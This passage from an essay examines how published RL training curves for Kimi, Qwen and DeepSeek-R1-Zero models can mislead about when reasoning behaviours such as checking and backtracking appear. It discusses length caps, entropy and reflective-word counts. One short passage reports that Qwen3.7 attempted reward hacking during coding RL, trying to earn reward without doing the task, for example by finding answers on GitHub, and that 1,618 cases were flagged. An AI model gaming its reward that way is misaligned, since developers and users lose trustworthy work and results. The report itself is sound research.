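Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the problems, since some training losses favour long responses. The slope therefore adds very little to the two curves it came from as evidence of when behaviours appear. It replaces the iteration numbers, the most useful part of the original panels, with a quantity that has several causes.

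### Runs with a comparison

The most precisely dated event in the report is a change the researchers made to the training data. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues trained a model on a uniform mix of easy and hard problems until iteration 24, where the plot marks a switch to hard problems only. This curriculum run ended up more accurate than a second run that kept the uniform mix throughout.

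This comparison is better evidence of cause than the twelve panels, because it shows what changed, when, and what happened in a run without the change. If the two curves separate only after iteration 24, the switch to hard problems is the obvious cause. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two training runs can differ by chance and the report gives no repeated runs. The plot also covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether the hard problems made the model check its work more or just made it better at mathematics.

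The mark on the plot also helps readers avoid mistaking a change in the training problems for a change in the model. Suppose that responses average 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 5,000 on hard ones. With an even mix, the average is 3,000 tokens. When training switches to hard problems only, the average jumps to 5,000 before the model has learned anything new. Without the mark, a reader could easily take this for the sudden appearance of a new way of reasoning. The number of words such as "wait" per response would probably jump as well, for the same reason. Measuring every checkpoint on a fixed set of test problems avoids this.

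Du and colleagues also compared their algorithm with ReST, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a model on the best of its own responses. Unlike ReST, the k1.5 algorithm lowers the probability of wrong responses, and it reached good accuracy with fewer training samples. The amount of training a model needs to reach a given accuracy therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the model. If reflection became common at iteration 50 in one run, we couldn't assume it would become common at the same point in a run with a different algorithm.

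### Training curves in later Kimi reports

Moonshot AI based the RL stage of its next large model, Kimi K2, on the k1.5 algorithm. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes that stage in detail, but without an accuracy or length curve. The plot it calls the overall training curve covers pre-training, the initial stage of text prediction.

Two of K2's training choices would have made such a curve harder to interpret. The engineers set a token limit on responses for each type of task, and cut off and penalised anything longer. They also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, as training went on. A high temperature early in training produces more varied responses, including unusual approaches. A count of backtracking in the training responses could therefore fall later because sampling had become less random, even if the model's weights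 had not changed.

The K2 report also shows how habits can pass from one model to the next. The engineers used k1.5 and other in-house models to generate candidate responses for K2's supervised training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that they then generated supervised examples for K2.5 with K2, its reasoning version K2 Thinking, and other in-house models. A way of checking answers that k1.5 learned during its cold start or RL could therefore have reached K2.5, in which case an RL curve for K2.5 would begin two generations after the habit first appeared.

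*Kimi K2.5* includes four panels of RL curves, which plot accuracy on visual benchmarks against "RL flops", a measure of training compute. The compute axis has no numbers, which makes the panels more like OpenAI's o1 plot than the numbered panels for k1.5. The vertical scales also differ, with labels running from 71% to 76% on one panel and from 62% to 78% on another, so lines that look equally steep can represent very different gains. None of the four panels shows response length or any behaviour.

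Before the RL shown in these curves, the engineers trained K2.5 on text-only examples. They had the model carry out image operations by writing Python code, and found that this was enough to get visual reasoning and tool use started. They credit the earlier pre-training on text and images together. Like the partly trained OLMo-2 model that could check its work when prompted, K2.5 apparently had these skills before anyone trained it on examples.

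#### Shorter responses and less checking

The Kimi K2.5 report also describes Toggle, a method for shortening responses. Its results are the most direct evidence in the Kimi reports that a model can change how it checks its work without the change showing in its accuracy. Toggle alternates between two kinds of training every few iterations. In one phase, the model can use the full token limit. In the other, once the model's average accuracy on a problem is high enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits within a token budget for that problem. The budget is set from the lengths of correct responses at the start of training and then stays fixed.

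Suppose the model now solves a problem nine times out of ten, and the problem has a budget of 8,000 tokens. A correct response of 9,000 tokens would earn 1 in the unrestricted phase and 0 in the budget phase. If the model used the last 1,000 tokens to recheck a correct answer, it would lose the entire reward in the budget phase because of that check.

When the engineers applied Toggle to K2 Thinking, its output became 25 to 30% shorter on average, with a negligible effect on benchmark scores. They report that repeated verifications and mechanical calculations became much less common. An accuracy curve for this run would have been nearly flat while the amount of checking dropped. This fits the finding in *First Try Matters* that reflection mostly confirms an answer the model already has. *Kimi K2.5* compares the model only before and after, without counting verifications or plotting their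 decline, so it doesn't show whether the drop was gradual or happened within the first budget phase.

The engineers alternated because they had found that models trained only under tight budgets often couldn't use extra tokens later and fell back on shortened reasoning. So a habit that looks redundant on one set of problems may be worth keeping for harder ones.

Between the finished models K2 Thinking and K2.5, scores rose as responses got shorter, the opposite of the k1.5 trend. On AIME 2025, K2 Thinking scored 94.5% with an average of about 30,000 tokens, and K2.5 scored 96.1% with about 25,000. On the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the score rose from 89.4% to 95.4% while the average fell from 35,000 tokens to 27,000. A line through the two AIME points would fall about 3 points per extra 10,000 tokens. That slope would be as bad an estimate of the effect of length as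 the positive k1.5 slope, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Response length has become harder to interpret in the newest models. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the RL stage of Moonshot AI's July 2026 model covered several levels of reasoning effort, as well as general, agentic and coding tasks. A single length curve for such a run would mix the effort levels together, so mean length would depend partly on how often the developers asked for each one.

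#### A curve for a named behaviour

One plot in *Kimi K2.5* tracks parallelism, rather than checking or backtracking, through training. K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and gives them to several subagents, which are copies of a model that work at the same time. The plot shows training accuracy rising smoothly while the level of parallelism gradually increases. Parallelism is much easier to track than reflection because the system creates each subagent and can count them without anyone interpreting the text.

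The engineers rewarded this behaviour directly, however. The total reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (reward for the task result)

The first part was included because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. The second part addressed the opposite problem, in which the orchestrator created many subagents without dividing the task usefully. This closely resembles a model writing "let me check" and checking nothing, since a plain count of subagents or phrases would go up in both cases.

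The tasks and limits also favoured parallel work. The engineers wrote prompts that were hard to complete one step at a time, and they measured the time used by the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 11 steps, the orchestrator's one plus the slowest subagent's ten. A single agent would need 20 steps to do the same work.

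The rise in parallelism is therefore good evidence that training can increase a behaviour when developers reward it, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour emerged because it helped with the tasks. The engineers reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so the later part of the curve could be more informative. If parallelism stayed high or kept rising after both weights reached zero, the reward for results and the limit on steps must have been enough to sustain it. A reader would need the schedule of the two weights alongside the curve to check this.

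## Qwen: the QwQ-32B announcement, Qwen3 and the GSPO curves

Alibaba's Qwen team published far less about its first large RL run than Moonshot AI did about k1.5. Qwen's March 2025 post announcing the reasoning model QwQ-32B covers the run in one paragraph and includes no training curve. It compares the finished model with DeepSeek-R1 and others.

Alibaba (2025) built QwQ-32B on its earlier Qwen2.5-32B and gave it a cold start before RL. In the first stage of RL, Qwen trained the model on mathematics and coding, rewarding correct final answers and code that passed tests. The announcement reports that "performance in both domains shows continuous improvement", but it doesn't give the number of training steps or any scores from during the run. The gains could therefore have come at a constant rate or mostly in the first tenth of training.

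Qwen then added a short second stage of RL for general skills such as following instructions, with no significant drop in mathematics or coding performance. The released model's reasoning behaviours could therefore come from pre-training, the cold start or either stage of RL. Alibaba released the weights, so anyone can count how often QwQ-32B checks its work, which outsiders couldn't do with o1's hidden chains of thought, but this gives only the final rate. Qwen doesn't describe the cold-start examples, so outsiders can't tell how much of the checking was there before RL.

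### Two scores from a 170-step run

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), published two months later, gives scores from the start and end of RL training. Over 170 steps on a set of 3,995 problems, the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with 235 billion parameters, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The exam has 30 problems, so the average number solved rose from 21.0 to 25.5. As with any pass@1 score, the gain of 4.5 problems could be spread over many more than that.

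The gain is too large to be luck. The report's account of the run omits the number of attempts behind each score, but the first score sets a minimum. One attempt at each of 30 problems could give 70.0% or 73.3%, but nothing in between. A score that rounds to 70.1% requires at least 23 attempts per problem, assuming every problem had the same number. With that many attempts, the calculation in the first section gives each score a standard error from luck of about 1.6 points, so the 15-point gain is roughly seven times the standard error of the difference.

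The path between the two scores is unknown. Qwen reports that training reward and validation performance improved consistently during the run, without manual changes to the settings. This rules out a long decline, but the model could have gained 12 of the 15 points in the first 40 steps.

It is also unclear how many responses a step covers. Qwen found that a large batch and many responses per problem helped, but gives neither number. If a step is one update on 512 responses, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the run used about 87,000 responses. If a step is a round of 8,192 responses, as in Cheng and colleagues' paper, the run used about 1.4 million.

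Qwen chose the 3,995 problems to be as challenging as possible while still "learnable" for the cold-start model. The report doesn't define "learnable", but it probably means that the cold-start model could already solve the problem occasionally. Qwen trained with GRPO, the method behind the advantage formula in the first section, which provides no training signal when every response to a problem is wrong. RL on problems the model can sometimes solve mainly makes successful approaches more frequent, so accuracy could rise without any new kind of reasoning.

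### Reasoning patterns inherited from QwQ-32B

The model already scored 70.1% at the start of this record, higher than the last point on o1's original training plot. Much of that skill probably came from the cold start, which used examples generated by QwQ-32B.

Qwen collected problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science, and removed those that an older model could answer without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then generated several responses to each remaining problem. Qwen discarded several kinds of response, including those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guessing, and trained the new model on a selection of the rest. Qwen said it aimed to "instill foundational reasoning patterns" while leaving room for RL to improve on them, so it preferred few examples and few training steps.

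Qwen3's cold start, like Kimi k1.5's, exposed the model to long reasoning before its first RL step. That reasoning came from QwQ-32B, which had already been through RL. If QwQ-32B learned to backtrack during RL, Qwen3 could have learned it by imitation. Backtracking would then have first appeared in the QwQ-32B run, which has no published curve.

The filtering could also have made checks more common in Qwen3's training examples than in QwQ-32B's output. Suppose QwQ-32B got half its responses right, and 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones contained a check. Half of all its responses would then contain a check, but after Qwen discarded the wrong ones, the share would rise to 60%.

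Even the base model may have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, because Qwen devoted one stage of pre-training, about 5 trillion tokens, to a mixture with more science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data.

The two training stages after the 170 steps barely changed the AIME 2024 score, which was 85.7% for the released model. For its smaller models, Qwen replaced most of this process with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Distillation gave better results than the full four stages and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. A small Qwen3 model may therefore have learned to check its answers without any RL of its own, in which case no RL record would show when the behaviour appeared.

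### What steady entropy leaves open

Qwen also reports that it kept the model's entropy stable or steadily rising during the run. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Here p_j is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. Developers usually plot the average over all tokens.

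Falling entropy can stall training. If the model becomes nearly certain at every point, its responses to a problem are almost identical. They then tend to be all correct or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. If entropy stays up, the model keeps trying different approaches, and RL can select among them.

A model's behaviour can change while its entropy stays steady. Suppose that after finishing a calculation, the model writes "wait" 20% of the time and "so" 80% of the time. The entropy at that point is 0.50. If training reverses the two probabilities, the model writes "wait" four times as often, but the entropy is still 0.50.

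*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain what came next. Only a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often determine the direction of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens.

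They also tracked the forks over a training run that applied RL directly to the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps. They took responses written by the final model and computed the entropy at every position under earlier checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they selected the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and calculated how many of these were also in the top 20% for the base model and for the final model. Positions chosen at random would overlap by 20% on average. The table gives the overlaps for most of the checkpoints.

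| Training step | Shared with the base model | Shared with the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.7% |
| 16 | 98.9% | 86.7% |
| 112 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| 160 | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| 480 | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| 800 | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| 864 | 87.5% | 96.6% |
| 1,280 | 87.1% | 97.3% |
| 1,360 | 86.7% | 100% |

The final model still shares 87% of its most uncertain positions with the base model. This suggests that RL mostly changed which tokens the model chooses at positions where the base model was already uncertain. But all the text came from the final model, so the comparison leaves out any uncertain positions that would have appeared only in the base model's own responses.

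The overlap with the base model fell abruptly twice, by nearly 6 points between steps 112 and 160 and by nearly 6 again between steps 800 and 864, although Wang and colleagues describe the change as gradual. These two intervals contain only 8% of the steps but about five sixths of the total change. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drops, which could come from a change in the training settings or from a real shift in how the model reasons. The Qwen3 record has only a first and last checkpoint, so drops like these would not be visible in it.

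### The GSPO curves

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, by Qwen researchers Zheng, Liu and colleagues (July 2025), includes training curves. Its purpose is to introduce a training algorithm, GSPO, and compare it with GRPO.

Both algorithms correct for the fact that the model changes between writing a response and learning from it. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately, while GSPO makes one comparison for the whole response and ignores the response if the two differ too much:

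ratio = (new probability of the response / old probability)^(1 / number of tokens)

Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's token-by-token corrections add noise that builds up over long responses and can make training collapse.

The figure plots training reward and three benchmark scores against training compute for a cold-started model built on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30 billion parameters. Readers can compare the two algorithms at equal compute, but they can't work out how long the run was because the paper gives neither the total GPU-hours nor the number of weight updates.

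The benchmarks differ in how noisy they are. AIME 2024 scores average 32 attempts per problem, which leaves about 1.3 points of random variation by the first section's calculation. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, average 8 attempts. Codeforces performance is an Elo rating, and the paper doesn't state how many attempts it is based on. How much a rating gain improves the chance of solving a problem also depends on the problem's difficulty. Under the standard Elo formula, a rise of 200 points takes the chance of success from 50% to 76% on a problem rated at the model's old level, but only from 1% to 3% on one rated 800 points higher.

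#### Changes during the run

Zheng and colleagues credit GSPO's continuing improvement to more training compute, regular updates to the problem set and a higher limit on response length. The horizontal axis shows only training compute, and neither the caption nor the text indicates when the problem set or the length limit changed.

A switch to harder problems would lower the average training reward in the GSPO run even if the model stayed the same. A switch would also shift the training average in the Kimi k1.5 curriculum experiment, but Du and colleagues marked theirs, so readers can allow for it. Readers can't do that for the GSPO reward curve, although the benchmark curves don't have this problem.

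However, a higher limit on response length can affect the benchmark curves. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit for their 32-billion-parameter model from about 20,000 tokens to 29,000, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. A similar rise in the GSPO figure could mean that the model had room to finish more responses, or to add checks that previously didn't fit. These explanations are hard to separate without a curve of response length and a count of checks, and the GSPO paper reports neither.

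"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" reports that once a GRPO run had collapsed, resuming from an earlier checkpoint often didn't save it, even with new settings, longer responses or different problems. Either the damage had begun while the scores still looked healthy, or the same cause produced a second collapse. If the damage had begun earlier, the drop in accuracy would be a late sign of it. A useful habit could likewise begin to spread well before accuracy rose.

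### Behaviour counts in QwenLong-L1

*QwenLong-L1*, a less prominent Alibaba report from May 2025, plots named behaviours over training steps, which the QwQ-32B, Qwen3 and GSPO publications do not. It describes models trained to answer questions about long documents. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to find and count four behaviours in the responses: backtracking, verification, grounding (looking up information in the document) and subgoal setting (splitting the question into parts).

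All four behaviours became steadily more common during RL as scores improved. The starting models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and already showed all four, so the plot is evidence about how the behaviours became more common, not how they first appeared.

The same report suggests that a rising count of these behaviours does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the models on more examples from DeepSeek-R1. This also made the behaviours much more common, but the 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose only from 64.2 to 65.0. With RL it reached about 68. The researchers attribute the small gain from fine-tuning to supervised training teaching a model to copy superficial features of good reasoning.

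A question about the cost of a company's debt shows how this can happen. The original 14-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer in 2,166 tokens. After supervised training, the model kept rechecking the same financial notes until it reached the 10,000-token limit without answering. After RL, it first counted six months of interest, then wrote that this was wrong, switched to a full year and got the right answer in 5,304 tokens.

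The labels are also debatable. The labelling model listed twelve cases of grounding in the original model's response, nine of which began with "Wait". In one of the twelve, the original model remarked that the offering cost was a one-time expense while interest was ongoing, without looking anything up. If the labelling model counted remarks like this throughout, the plotted totals are too high. The trend could still be real if such errors were equally common at every checkpoint.

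The training setup could also explain part of the increase. The researchers first trained on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, then up to 60,000. If the counts come from training responses, grounding could have risen in the second phase because the longer inputs contained more to look up.

The project's next model began even further from a base model. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which was already a reasoning model.

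### Qwen reports since late 2025

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, December 2025), by some of the GSPO researchers, documents its curves much better than the GSPO paper does. It plots training reward, benchmark score, entropy and a measure of numerical mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights. The main experiments use 4,096 mathematics problems and another cold-started version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

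Each weight update uses 1,024 responses and takes 5 to 6 GPU-hours, so 1,000 updates use about a million responses and 5,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours. The same conversion isn't possible for the 170-step Qwen3 run. The benchmark score covers 90 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. Using 90 problems instead of 30 reduces the noise by a factor of √3, from about 1.3 points to 0.8.

The extra curves help identify failures. When the researchers removed a correction for the mismatch, training quickly collapsed and entropy fell sharply. A reader who saw only the accuracy curve might have blamed the problems or the model's reasoning. But the paper describes no plot of response length or any reasoning behaviour.

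The paper's last experiment gives evidence on how much inherited patterns matter. Zheng and colleagues gave a small experimental Qwen model three cold starts, with examples from Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After long RL, all three versions reached similar scores. They conclude that differences between cold starts should disappear with enough RL, and that developers should worry less about them.

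This is reasonable evidence about accuracy, but it reveals little about where checking comes from, because all three teachers were reasoning models and every version in the experiment had a cold start. Similar scores also don't imply similar reasoning, since one version might check every step while another checks only its final answer. Counting how often each behaviour appears in the three runs would show whether RL had erased their inherited habits or only made their scores similar.

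Qwen's 2026 announcements use a different kind of plot. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, from February, shows the model's average rank on five benchmarks for AI agents improving as Qwen added more RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Rank depends on rivals' scores as well as the model's own. A one-point gain could move the model up three places if several rivals have nearly the same score, while a ten-point gain might not move it at all if the next rival is far ahead. The post describes no curve for response length or checking.

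Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, from May, has another plot of the same type. It also gives a count from RL of an unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, which means trying to earn the reward without doing the task, such as by finding the correct answer on GitHub. Qwen used the model to search records of its coding runs for such attempts. Over experiments lasting more than 80 hours, the model flagged 1,618 cases and added 13 detection rules. The post gives only the total, so readers can't tell whether the cases came early or late. Even a dated count would be hard to interpret, because new rules can make a behaviour seem to increase when the detector has only become better at finding it.

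Alibaba (2026) states that it scaled up RL environments and compute together for Qwen3.8-Max, announced in August, but gives no training curve. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an account of the release, notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or disclosed the training data or methods. Qwen had promised a technical report with both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL training, still listed the Qwen3.5 report as forthcoming.

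## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one training run reported twice

Most of the Kimi and Qwen curves begin after a cold start, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without one. It started RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek later published counts of reflective words over the run, as well as accuracy and length curves.

DeepSeek first described the R1-Zero run in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account in *Nature* that September, and DeepSeek updated its original report to match in January 2026. The fuller account reports more training steps, a higher final score and a change to the length cap that DeepSeek had not mentioned before. The cap changed at almost the same point in training as a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait", which Guo and colleagues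 present as the model's "aha moment".

### What the base model had already seen

DeepSeek set up the run partly to watch behaviours develop. It prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, but deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or use a particular strategy.

Scores from DeepSeek's main R1 model suggest how much of the improvement a cold start would have hidden. R1-Zero began RL at 15.6% on AIME 2024. An early version of R1, the same base model after a cold start but before RL, scored 59.0%, so an RL curve for that model would have started about 43 points higher.

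The base model had still been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the pre-training data included a large amount of mathematics and code. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have included o1's reasoning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

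*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. Self-reflection therefore probably appeared before step 0 even in this run, and the R1-Zero curves are mainly evidence about how it became more common during RL.

### Where the two sets of curves end

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* interprets the plots as covering about 8,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a reader's notes comparing DeepSeek's two accounts of the run, puts the end at about 8,500 steps.

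This small disagreement matters because DeepSeek raised the length cap at about step 8,200. The curves lie entirely under the old cap if they ended at step 8,000, but include about 300 steps under the new one if they ended at 8,500. The January text describes steady improvement and doesn't mention a jump, which fits the earlier end slightly better.

The curves in *Nature* continue to 10,400 steps and a score of 77.9%. They also start at 15.6%, so this is almost certainly the same run with about 2,000 more steps. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* had noted that both original plots looked as if they could still rise.

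The AIME score rose by 62.3 points in total, 55.4 of them (89%) by the end of the first curve. The remaining 6.9 points are probably not due to chance. With 16 attempts per problem, as in the January plot, that gain is about 2.5 times its standard error from random variation between attempts.

The two accounts also give scores for R1-Zero on other benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

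| Benchmark | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,444 |

The Codeforces rating, MATH-500 score and LiveCodeBench score are exactly the same after another 2,000 training steps, which is surprising. DeepSeek may have carried some results over from the earlier checkpoint. If so, the September column mixes results from two checkpoints, and only the AIME pass@1 score clearly comes from the end of the longer run.

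The unchanged majority vote could be real. A score of 86.7% means that the most common answer was right on 26 of the 30 problems. The model may have become more reliable on those 26, which would raise pass@1 but not the majority-vote score. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)* suggests that DeepSeek may have artificially extended one line in the newer AIME plot, because the line goes flat at the end. If that line shows the majority vote, a flat stretch is not suspicious in itself, since the score can only change in steps of 3.3 points.

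Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, mistakenly attributed the rise from 71.0% to 86.7% to a tweak to the RL. The higher figure comes from majority voting, a way of scoring that doesn't change the model.

#### From steps to compute

The fuller account also lets readers convert steps into compute. Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero generated about 2 trillion tokens, but it had to guess the batch size and assumed 65,536 responses per step, when the actual number was 512. At Epoch AI's estimate of 4,000 tokens per response on average, the first 8,000 steps produced about 16 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the original estimate. The whole run took about 101,000 GPU-hours.

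Epoch AI puts the mean length at about 8,000 tokens by the end of the January curves. The cap changed 79% of the way through the training steps. If the mean length never fell below 8,000 tokens after the January curves end, at most about two thirds of the run's text had been generated when the cap changed.

### Easy problems levelled off early

The *Nature* supplement reports R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH problems at each difficulty level, from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5 from about 55% to 90%.

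An overall average would have hidden most of this. The test set has 500 problems, 43 of them at level 1. If the rest were divided evenly among the other four levels, the gains at levels 4 and 5 would have raised the overall score by about 12 points, even though accuracy on the hardest problems rose by 35 points.

The breakdown also suggests that as the model mastered the easy problems, a larger share of its learning came from harder ones. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses will be correct in 44% of rounds, and it learns nothing from the problem in those rounds. If it solves the problem 55% of the time, this almost never happens. On harder problems, the model's first approach was more likely to fail, so a second attempt was more useful. The shift towards these problems could therefore explain a late rise in backtracking without any sudden discovery.

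Accuracy on the easier levels reached 90% early in training, when the model almost never used the word "wait". The model could evidently solve those problems without it, though it may have checked its work using different words.

### Ten reflective words

DeepSeek asked three people to think of words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into one list: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

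Several of the ten words have ordinary uses. A mathematics answer may "evaluate" an expression, a programming answer may discuss an "error" message, and "but" can join almost any two statements. The supplement doesn't describe anyone reading the responses to check how often the words marked real reflection.

"Wait" was only a small part of the combined count. The vertical axis runs to 14,000 in the plot of all ten words and to 1,400 in the plot of "wait" alone. If both lines come close to the top of their plots, "wait" made up about a tenth of the total at its peak. Most of the gradual rise must have come from the other nine words.

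The ten counted words are all English, but R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that language mixing got worse during RL unless the model was rewarded for keeping to one language. R1-Zero had no such reward. If it wrote more Chinese as training went on, the count would miss a growing share of its reflection.

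#### More numerous but probably less dense

The supplement doesn't state how many responses each count covers. The numbers on the axis are too large to be averages per response, so they are presumably totals. If each point covers the 512 responses in one training step, a count of 14,000 would mean about 27 reflective words per response. If it covers the 8,192 responses that the model wrote in each round, the figure would be 1.7.

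The responses also got longer during the run. If every point covers the same number of responses, the change in density is:

change in words per token = (growth in word count) / (growth in response length)

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that thinking grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens but doesn't give an exact starting average, so the table uses several possible starting lengths. For the later average, it uses Epoch AI's figure of 8,000 tokens. A value below 1 means reflective words became less frequent per token.

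| Mean length at start (tokens) | Growth in length | Density if count rose 5-fold | Density if count rose 7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16-fold | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 10-fold | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 8-fold | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 1,600 | 5-fold | 1.00 | 1.40 |

If the average response started in the hundreds of tokens, the ten words appeared more often in each response but less often per token. The responses also grew again after the cap changed, which would further lower the words' frequency per token at the end of the run. This conclusion could be wrong if DeepSeek counted the words in different responses from those in the length plot. If the model used more Chinese as training went on, that would also make the frequency look lower than it was.

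"Wait" is probably an exception. Its count started near zero, so it almost certainly grew by a larger factor than response length did. Both results could be true if the model increasingly replaced "however" with "wait", while the rest of its reasoning grew faster than either.

A lower density doesn't mean the model reflected less on each problem. A 500-token response with one check and an 8,000-token response with six checks both fit the first row of the table. The longer response contains more checking, but most of its extra text is not checking.

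### The length cap at step 8,200

DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, then raised the cap to 65,536. Guo and colleagues say this change made both accuracy and response length jump at that step.

The January 2025 account of R1-Zero's training didn't give a length cap or mention a change to one. If its curves ended at step 8,000, the cap didn't change within the plotted period. But the account also said that the growth in thinking time was not the result of "external adjustments". The main text in *Nature* repeats this claim, attributing the growth to intrinsic adaptation "rather than external modifications", while the paper's methods section attributes the jump to the new cap. The January 2026 revision has the same inconsistency. The claim may be fair for the first 8,200 steps, but it can't be right for the jump.

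#### How a higher cap could change the curves

Raising the cap has an immediate effect that requires no learning, as already noted for Kimi k1.5. Suppose that the mean response length was 8,000 tokens and 5% of responses were reaching the old limit. If all of these truncated responses continued to the new limit, the mean would rise to about 9,600. If half of them reached a correct answer, accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

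Raising the cap also has a slower effect. A response that found its mistake after 30,000 tokens often had no room to finish under the old cap, so it earned no reward for being correct. Once such responses could finish and earn that reward, RL would make similar ones more likely. This would take many updates and should appear on the plot as a slope, whereas the immediate effect should appear as a vertical step. The description of a jump "at the 8.2k step" fits the immediate effect better.

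However, raising the training cap may not have immediately affected the AIME curve. According to the supplement, DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests. If it used that limit for every point on the AIME curve, the test responses had no more room after step 8,200 than before, and any rise in accuracy must have come from changes to the weights. If it raised the test limit along with the training cap, some or all of the jump could have come from the extra room. Neither account gives the limit DeepSeek used for the curve.

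#### Which came first

The published descriptions don't establish whether the spikes in "wait" began before or after the change of cap. DeepSeek places the spikes after step 8,000 and the change at step 8.2k. Both numbers are rounded, and the gap between them is only about 2% of the width of a 10,400-step plot. The first spike could have come at step 8,050, before the change, or at 8,300, after it.

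If the first spike came before the change, the new cap can't have caused it. If it came afterwards, the cap could have caused it in three ways:

- Responses that used to stop at 32,768 tokens became longer, with "wait" as frequent as before.
- The newly available text contained "wait" unusually often, because the longest responses tend to be those in which the model is stuck and keeps starting again.
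- The model learned to use the word more, because long responses that recovered from a mistake could now earn a reward.

The model changed only in the third case. The first case can at most double the count, because doubling the cap alone can make a response at most twice as long. Going from occasional use to large spikes sounds like more than a doubling, so longer text probably doesn't explain all of it. The second case could raise the count by much more. A single 65,536-token response that repeated "wait" every 50 tokens would contain about 1,300 of them, almost enough to reach the top of the plot on its own.

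The irregular shape is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Spikes would be expected if a few very long responses supplied much of the total. If most responses had started to include a "wait" or two, the count should have risen to a new level and stayed near it. A plot of the share of responses containing "wait" would help show which explanation is right.

#### Other changes during the run

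The training schedule could also affect the counts. DeepSeek penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps. One replacement was due at step 8,000, close to the spikes, but it is an unlikely cause because the 19 earlier replacements apparently had no similar effect.

The run also went through the training problems 1.6 times, so from about step 6,500 the model was repeating problems it had already practised. DeepSeek may have counted reflective words in the model's responses to these problems. If so, the repetition would, if anything, have lowered the counts, because familiar problems should need less rethinking.

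### The "aha moment"

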